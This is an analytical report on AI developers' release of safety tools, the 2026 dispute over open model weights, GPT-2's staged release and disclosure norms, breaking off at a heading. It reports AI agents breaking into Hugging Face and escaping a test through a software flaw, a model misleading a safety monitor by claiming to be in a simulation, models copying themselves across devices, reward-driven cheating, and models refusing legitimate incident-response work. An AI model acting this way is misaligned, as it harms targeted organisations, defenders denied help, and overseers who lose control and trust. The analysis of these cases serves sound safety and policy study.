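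### Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have mostly released practical security software. Meta published LlamaFirewall in April 2025. It scans an AI agent's inputs for hidden instructions, checks whether the agent's reasoning still fits the user's request, and looks for flaws in code the agent writes. In Meta's own tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to under 2%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. The code is under the MIT licence, while the model that scans prompts is under Meta's more restrictive Llama licence.

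Meta's commitment to openness has weakened. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Both statements were about models, and neither promised any particular safety tool.

Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, also under the MIT licence. It sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts and scores the replies, automating the work of red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's red team had been using it on the company's products. It is unclear whether the code for MDASH, Microsoft's flaw scanner, is also public.

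Nvidia has the longest list of the three. Its NeMo Guardrails, released in April 2023, lets a developer set rules for what a chatbot may discuss or do. Its garak scanner, which began as an independent project, tests models for weaknesses such as leaking private data. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence. Nvidia also publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, but CUDA, the software that ties many AI programs to its chips, remains proprietary.

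### SpaceXAI and Mistral

SpaceXAI has the clearest record of a missed promise. Elon Musk, who controls the company, has said it would publish each older Grok model once the next one was ready. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, under a licence that restricts using them to train other models. Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. In July 2026, when the company was already selling Grok 4.5, it still said it planned to publish its Grok weights but gave no date, so it appears to have missed the deadline by at least five months.

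The broken promise was about weights, so keeping it would not necessarily have made anyone safer. SpaceXAI has published little safety software of its own, and its coding agent, Grok Build, isn't a safety tool. Slater and colleagues chose Grok 4.5 for their study partly as an example of a model with fewer guardrails.

Mistral, a French developer, published the weights of its safety filter Shieldstral in August 2026, when the alliance's longer membership list came out. It has released many of its models openly but kept others closed, including Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

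### The leading Chinese open-weight developers

Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models but have released few safety tools to go with them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 27 July as the planned release date for the model's weights. Slater and colleagues were using Kimi K3 as one of their three open judges by October, so Moonshot seems to have released the weights as promised, though perhaps not on the planned date.

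Much of the published safety testing of these models comes from outsiders. The British and American government institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, and independent researchers used Petri in evaluating the earlier Kimi K2.5. Alibaba is a partial exception because in September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that detect unsafe prompts and replies, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

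Open weights contribute to safety research even without such tools, because researchers can use the models as judges or study their internals without asking permission. But these companies generally keep their training data private.

### Rules on publishing research

Some companies also restrict what their researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its approval process for papers. Researchers had to convince more colleagues that a paper should be published, and the company could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publication might have looked like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it published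 them under a responsible disclosure policy.

Gemma Scope 2, which came out eight months later with a technical paper, shows that the rules did not stop all safety research. Outsiders can't tell whether the rules stopped some of it, because they see only the papers that pass review. Work on an open model like Gemma is also probably easier to approve than a paper about a weakness in Gemini. If the company applied a six-month wait to a paper about a flaw that rivals' models share, those rivals would go without the warning for six months.

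OpenAI and Anthropic have long distinguished safety research from research that makes models more capable. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in general while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. This principle seems sensible, but it is hard to apply when a finding belongs to both groups. For example, a detailed account of how agents escaped a test would help people build better tests, but it might also help someone build a better attacker.

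Researchers share information with outsiders through informal conversations as well as formal papers. Tomek Korbak co-wrote a technical report that OpenAI published in 2026 on predicting a model's safety by simulating its deployment. OpenAI dismissed him that autumn in the dispute over his communication with METR. Whatever the facts of that dispute, a company can keep publishing safety research while its staff become more cautious about talking informally with evaluators.

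### Whether alliance membership predicts openness

Membership in the alliance is a poor predictor of how much safety work a company releases. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not join, and each has published at least one substantial tool. Among the members, Nvidia and Microsoft have published a good deal and SpaceXAI very little. Most of the important releases came months or years before July 2026, so the alliance can't have caused them. It did lead to Model Risk Bench and may lead to other releases.

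What a company sells seems to be a better guide to what it releases. Nvidia and Microsoft give away software that makes AI safer to use on their chips and cloud services. Anthropic's Petri works on Claude without exposing Claude's weights, and Google built Gemma Scope for a model it was already giving away. None of these companies gave up much of what it sells. The tools are no less useful for that, but it helps explain why companies release many tools and little of the material that outsiders would need to check a leading closed model, such as its weights, its full reasoning and the records of its failures.

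In the table, "unclear" means that the tool's upkeep in 2026 is uncertain.

| Developer | Promised | Released | Still maintained | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment tools open to all developers | Circuit tracing (May 2025), Petri (October 2025), Bloom (December 2025) | Petri, by Meridian Labs, and Bloom as part of Petri 3.0; circuit tracing unclear | Claude's weights |
| OpenAI | Safety tools alongside open models; in 2023, wide sharing of Superalignment's results | gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), teen policies (March 2026) | Yes, as a research preview | Weights and full reasoning of its leading models; most July transcripts |
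| Google DeepMind | Tools to speed up safety research | Gemma Scope (July 2024), Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Both versions still available | Gemini's weights and matching tools; some papers, for up to six months |
| Meta | No specific promise on safety tools | LlamaFirewall (April 2025) | Unclear | Some models, since its change of tone in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Contributions to the alliance | PyRIT (February 2024) | Unclear | Possibly MDASH's code |
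| Nvidia | Open tools for defenders | NeMo Guardrails (April 2023), garak, NOOA (July 2026) | NOOA is new; the others unclear | CUDA |
| SpaceXAI | Weights of older Grok models, with Grok 3 due around February 2026 | Grok 2.5 weights (August 2025), Grok Build (July 2026) | Unclear | Apparently Grok 3 and later weights |
| Mistral | Contributions to the alliance | Shieldstral (August 2026) | New | Some models, including Medium 3 |
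| Moonshot | Kimi K3 weights by 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 weights | New | Training data |
| Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek | No specific promise on safety tools | Model weights, including GLM-5.2 | Unclear | Training data |
| Alibaba | No specific promise on safety tools | Qwen3Guard (September 2025) | Unclear | Training data |

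## The dispute over open model weights

Hugging Face and 24 other organisations asked the US government not to rush into restricting open-weight models, three days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They argued that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that publishing weights could just as easily make AI less safe.

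### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation were also among the first signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Microsoft led the effort, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

The immediate cause was a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, rather than the attack. It had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it suspected of stealing American research through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Four days before the letter came out, the administration was reportedly also reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's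 *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

In the letter, which doesn't mention China, the signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They supported targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models, but not broad limits on distillation, which developers also use legitimately.

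OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and Microsoft (2026) counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic was not among them. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft, one of the original signatories, resells other developers' closed models. Many of the other original signatories stand to gain from open models. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI and Google signed, because their leading models are closed.

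The signatories' argument about safety runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.
2. Open models give that ability to many teams, which can find and repair more flaws between them.
3. Closed models are not safe by default. People can steal or misuse them, and they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".
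4. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure.

The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They thought the benefits justified the risk.

The third point was timely because outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI's agents were doing in May and June. The first point is a good reason to give defenders capable models, but access to closed models would also do that. Attackers can download the same open weights as defenders, and the letter doesn't quite show that defenders gain more from them.

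The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. The comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Neither open-source projects nor developers who release weights can force anyone to install a fix. Most software users want the fixed version, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the old one.

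### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July, in a post on Anthropic's website, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, since legitimate American businesses are not the people likely to misuse a model. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

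His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and he thought the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could be riskier in these cases, because developers can hardly monitor them or apply safeguards, and cannot withdraw them.

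He proposed three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which in his view can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To be effective, the tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China.

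Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

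This is a good reply to Amodei's word "necessarily", but the signatories were writing mainly about computer security. Defenders can often repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. Even in computing, the balance depends on who is defending. Suppose a new open model lets attackers and defenders find the same flaw on the same day. A cloud company might repair its servers within two days, while a hospital that updates its equipment twice a year could be vulnerable for six months.

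Amodei wanted to settle such questions with rigorous tests before release. Tests can show what a model can do, but tests alone can't show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, because that also depends on how quickly the hospital installs its updates.

The same test would also be harder for an open-weight developer to pass. A closed developer can test a model together with its filters and monitoring, and improve them later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing an open-weight model in the worst case, after someone has deliberately trained it to be harmful, because anyone who downloads the weights can do this. The stricter test makes sense, but open-weight developers may reasonably see it as a heavier burden. Amodei did write that testing should decide whether open models carry extra risk, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio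 that might make them safer.

### Princen's broader claim

On 14 October Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, told Bloomberg TV that "by definition, there's more risk" with open models. Eight days earlier, the French developer Mistral had launched a large model whose weights it planned to publish later that month. In *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, Constantin (2026) contrasts Princen's claim with Amodei's position, which depends on whether a particular model is dangerous, and notes Princen's commercial interest.

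The two men agree more than the wording suggests, since Amodei also thought that open weights potentially carry a higher risk. Princen's claim is plausible for misuse when comparing open and closed copies of the same model, because publishing the weights removes some of the developer's means of preventing it. The claim is not true by definition when comparing different models, because a weak open model can be less dangerous than a strong closed one. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were all closed.

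Some evidence supports Princen's worry about models now in use. Constantin reports that the safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. In a separate experiment, an Anthropic research team got small models to copy themselves across cheap Android TV boxes, and every model the team used was open.

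### Hugging Face's investigation as a test case

In July, Hugging Face needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its staff first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and Hugging Face said the models' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

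The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on their own machines. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it had to leave the company.

Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious in its written account, where it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models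 and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

The main alternative is verified access, in which a closed developer relaxes its safeguards for approved defenders, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of its own scheme as of October 2026. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis.

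| What an investigator needs | GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Anthropic's Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| A model that will examine attack material | Yes | Mostly, though Anthropic warns of some remaining refusals |
| A model that is ready at once | Yes, with suitable hardware and staff | Yes if already approved; otherwise Anthropic aims to decide within two days |
| Evidence that stays in-house | Yes | Usually no, because Anthropic retains data to watch for misuse |
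| Access that nobody can withdraw | Yes | No |

If a company applies only after discovering a break-in, approval could take longer than Hugging Face's analysis did. Companies can easily avoid this by applying in advance, but Hugging Face's account doesn't mention having done so. Approval might not have been enough, since the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models before October, and Fable was one of the two models Hugging Face had tried.

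The risk of losing access is harder to remove. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that security leaders, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government to reverse the decision, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers. The block had evidently ended for Hugging Face by mid-July, but a company attacked in June could have lost a tool it was counting on. The protest also shows that many defenders want closed models, as long as they can use them.

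Sacks gave another example, saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This example is more about refusals than open weights. He posted it on 19 July, when Moonshot had launched the model but was not due to publish its weights for another week. Whoever used the model to fix the bugs presumably did so through Moonshot's hosted service, so a closed model with fewer refusals could have done the same.

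Hugging Face's case shows a need for models that will do forensic work without delay. Verified access could meet most of that need if companies arrange it beforehand. Open weights offer more independence from any one supplier or government. They also offer more privacy, which matters for a company whose evidence is full of live passwords. But Hugging Face is unusually good at running open models, and a small company might find an approved hosted service more practical.

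### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse, and it would be useful to attackers for the same reason. Z.ai can no longer withdraw it from either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes several levels of access between a wholly private model and a downloadable one. At one of them, outsiders can fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) through the developer's service, as with GPT-5. A developer can open up access to a model gradually, but it can't reverse the release once it publishes the weights.

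*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. None of these measures works on copies that other people run privately. Refusals trained into the model can remain after download, but users can often remove them easily.

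Fine-tuning is only one way to do that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also lists editing the model directly, merging it with another one, and steering its internal activity as it runs. Current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against this range of methods. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering and on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge altogether. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls these approaches promising but early-stage, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says private companies currently have limited incentives to make such safeguards robust.

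AISI also measured how far open models were behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from simple ones to problems that call for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

A harder test used simulated company networks. A full attack on one of them took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the two open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests.

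That range seems to fit GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step attack, DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's model therefore probably trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI had not tried to maximize the open models' performance.

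The lag between closed and open models may grow. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

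AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. This is a reason to delay publishing the weights of the most capable models, but the delay helps only if closed developers give enough defenders access and governments don't block it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody has clearly established how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. Without an open model, an attacker may still be able to trick a closed one into helping, or manage without AI. The July attack does not settle the question, because the attacking models were closed and OpenAI itself had reduced their refusals.

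### How much outside safety research depends on open weights

Research on a model's internal workings depends almost entirely on open weights. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason all seven of its models are open-weight. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines how safety behaviour inside a model is tied to the language in use, needed access to every layer of three models. The researchers trained 60 sparse autoencoders for the Llama and Qwen models and used Google's ready-made Gemma Scope for the third. AISI says some of its own safety research also needs weights.

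Much of this work is on small models, however. The three models in *When Safety Speaks a Language* have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* used the largest version of each model that would run on the largest single graphics processor the researchers had. Publishing the weights of a trillion-parameter model does little for a university group that can't afford to run it. Findings from small models may also not apply to agents, like those in the July attack, that work for days on difficult tasks.

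The best figures on the use of open-weight models cover all of science, not just safety. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to find 157,446 that used a language model in the research. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, which are more likely to be research on AI itself, 87.2% used at least one open-weight model.

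These figures show how common open models are, but not how much researchers depend on them. Papers that compare many models routinely include open ones, and researchers may choose a model because it is cheap. OpenAI's GPT family, which Dunivin counts as closed, was still the most common in both groups. He also found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, and that researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for much of the recent growth. He concludes that scientists are not turning to open science in general.

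Outsiders can study a model's behaviour without its weights. AISI, for example, learned useful things about Claude and GPT-5 with Petri. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls closed models generally unsuitable even for evaluating and comparing models, because outsiders don't know enough about them to rule out other explanations for a result. Given AISI's findings, that seems too strong for safety work. But open models make behavioural studies easier to repeat, since a developer can change or retire a closed model at any time.

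### What open weights can and cannot reveal

Publishing model weights does not disclose incidents at closed developers. If every company that signed the letter published all its models, the public would still not know what happened inside OpenAI in May and June, or what its agents wrote to each other, because that information is in transcripts and staff messages. The weights of the research model behind the attack would not contain it either, although outsiders could use them to test whether the model behaved the same way again. METR could not run that model during its investigation. Publishing the weights of a model so persistent at hacking would be a reckless way to solve that problem, when OpenAI could have let METR run the model on OpenAI's premises.

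Open-weight developers can be secretive too. Publishing weights does not oblige a company to report what its models did in internal tests, and the letter's signatories did not promise to do so.

Open weights could make some incidents harder to trace. When Hugging Face first announced the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own records to trace break-ins back to their models. If somebody had attacked Hugging Face with GLM-5.2 running on a private computer, Z.ai would have had no records to search.

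Open weights are more useful once outsiders know what kind of failure to look for. With enough computing power, a university group could use an open-weight model to repeat Anthropic's August experiment on rewarding a model for cheating, then publish the result for others to check. But Anthropic based that experiment partly on OpenAI's disclosures about the July attack, and researchers could not have gotten that information from open models.

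## The case for withholding, from GPT-2 to software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a language model, GPT-2, because it feared people would misuse it. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but developers and their critics still use many of the arguments that came out of the dispute.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and could stay coherent for several paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced it on 14 February and described withholding the full version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company was worried about fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released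 the smallest of four versions immediately and the rest over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Announcement describing the full model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First edition of Solaiman and colleagues' report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and code for a detector |

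OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement had prompted the talk, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest in misuse.

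It is hard to say whether the delay prevented anything. Little visible misuse might mean that the staged release worked, that the fear was exaggerated, or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing in private.

The delay gave outsiders time to study the model. Four research organisations worked with OpenAI, some under legal agreements that gave them access to the unpublished versions. In a Cornell University study, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies and found that it picked up each one fairly quickly. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95%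 accuracy.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, reported that many academics thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. Packt Hub collected posts from two AI researchers who criticized the decision. Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", and Mark Riedl wrote that withholding the model made it look more important while stopping others from replicating the work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

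Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated the model but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. By November, OpenAI had conceded that secrecy would not stop a motivated group from replicating GPT-2, now that OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions.

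According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 in May 2019 but decided not to release the large model. Clément Delangue, who later demanded OpenAI's transcripts, wrote Hugging Face's ethical analysis of that release. Withholding the model is compatible with demanding the transcripts, since a model that anyone can run and the records of a past attack carry different risks.

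Later developers also widened access in steps, though not always successfully. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats staged release as one of several methods and notes that it has no standard length. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends using the time between stages for outside audits, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access so that auditors have less reason to fear losing it if they report something unflattering. OpenAI now largely skips the last stage, keeping the weights of its leading models private.

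### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, that the effects of openness depend on what is shared. He thought that sharing safety techniques and a project's goals was probably good, but that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities might be harmful in the long run, because it would bring rivals closer together. A developer six months ahead could spend two months on extra safety work and still lead, but if publication had cut its lead to one month, the same work would put it behind.

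Bostrom was concerned about competition between developers, while Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, dealt with deliberate misuse. They noticed that both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI used the field's phrase "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that researchers often keep a software flaw quiet for only about a month, much less time than OpenAI was taking. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software would apply to AI.

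In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The same is true of defenders, but three further things affect how much defenders gain:

- how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

The last two make the biggest difference between fields. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically over the internet. Publishing a flaw therefore tends to help defenders, at least after the software's maker has had time to repair it. Publishing how to make a dangerous virus may not help them, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine.

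Physical objects can be just as hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, since the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Social habits may be harder still to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no software update can make everyone stop relying on it.

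How much a researcher publishes also affects how many people it helps to attack. Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out some attack. Fifty could work out the method unaided, and 600 could not use it even with a full scientific paper. The paper helps the 350 in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If the researcher also releases a program that all but 100 of the 1,000 can run, that group grows to 850.

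"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" rejects a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons that way, everything gets published, so the paper suggests that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. It tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This analysis leaves out other benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account.

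The incidents of 2026 are mostly closer to the software case. Nobody set out to attack Hugging Face. In an appendix on accidents, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the main remedy for an accident is to fix the technology, which its developer can do. Irregular, for example, soon fixed the faults in its test environments. The models' recklessness is harder to fix because it comes from training, but secrecy does not make that easier. Any working attack method in the agents' transcripts is the part of an incident most like the virus, but its target is usually software that somebody can repair.

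### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers have an established way of handling such methods, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. Somebody finds a flaw and privately sends the software's maker enough evidence to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the two sides discuss a date for publication. If many companies use the same code, a neutral coordinator may contact them all.
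3. The maker writes and tests a repair while the finder stays quiet.
4. The maker releases the repair with a notice telling users to install it.
5. The finder publishes the details, often after a further pause so that users can install the repair. If the maker has missed the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long given software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives them 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker releases a fix by the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the release. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline.

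The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, since it can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring it. The finder also doesn't have to trust the maker's judgement about when the public is ready. In July 2025 Project Zero went further and began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline's expiry date about a week after reporting a flaw. The announcements contain no technical details, and the team evidently thought it could reveal that a problem existed without helping attackers much.

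OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in software made by JFrog, whose products store and distribute code. JFrog received a report of the flaw and repaired it. Before the end of that month, OpenAI told the public that its agents had exploited an unknown flaw. This announcement gave readers the important fact about the escape without revealing much to would-be attackers.

This approach suits an AI incident when an identifiable party can fix the problem, as Services Australia could in the Medicare case. It is less suited to a fault in how models learn, because several developers might share the fault and none might know how to fix it. There could still be a deadline for disclosing that the fault exists. Google set no such deadline for its three break-ins.

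### Reasons that protect the public

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011. In AI, prompts that reliably defeat a released model's safeguards are an obvious example. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay mostly critical of secrecy, accepts that developers should not publish such prompts if the model is capable enough to be dangerous. The same reasoning applies to working exploits and stolen passwords in an agent's transcript.

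The case for withholding rarely justifies concealing that an incident happened. The main exception is when disclosing even that much would help attackers find the flaw, as an announcement about the Medicare portal might have done while the portal was still online. That is a reason to delay disclosure until the flaw is repaired.

Another worry is that published tests will end up in later models' training data. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The transcripts from July probably contain many ExploitGym problems and attempts at solving them, so OpenAI would have a fair reason to remove those passages. That would not be a reason to withhold how many agents took part or what they wrote to each other about the attack.

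A stranger version of the worry is that models might learn to misbehave by reading about misbehaving models. The essay credits Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, with naming this "self-fulfilling misalignment". If the effect is real, it would be the best public-spirited argument for hiding incidents altogether, because even a summary could do harm. But Turner does not want people to stop sharing their concerns, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among the trillions of words used in training. He suggests that developers instead filter the training data, which they can do without keeping anything from human readers.

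Publishing the details of a safeguard can help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed this problem in connection with fake text, where someone with a copy of a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. OpenAI accepted this risk when it published its GPT-2 detector, because the detector would also help researchers. A developer might reasonably withhold the exact rules of a monitor that it relies on every day. But it can still describe the type of failure, as Anthropic did with the monitor that was misled by Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation.

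The hardest case is safety research that also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made chatbots commercially successful. One commenter on the essay says much of the safety research at large developers is on scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them. The commenter thinks companies won't want to publish this work by default because it is so useful for improving models.

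Bostrom's argument applies most directly here, and nobody in the discussion has a good way of separating the safe parts from the rest. The essay suggests that a trusted intermediary might decide which parts are safe. It also observes that a company that withholds such work for the public's sake can still use it, so outsiders can't tell a responsible motive from a commercial one. The argument is about methods, however, and announcing that agents broke into another company teaches rivals very little about building better agents.

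Developers may also fear causing a false alarm. The essay allows a short delay when early findings are easy to misread, so that people will believe a real warning later. Anthropic's mistaken first explanation of its incidents shows that the problem is real. OpenAI seems to have rejected this reason for silence, at least in its written policy. In its September 2026 framework, it promises to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports.

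### Reasons that protect the company

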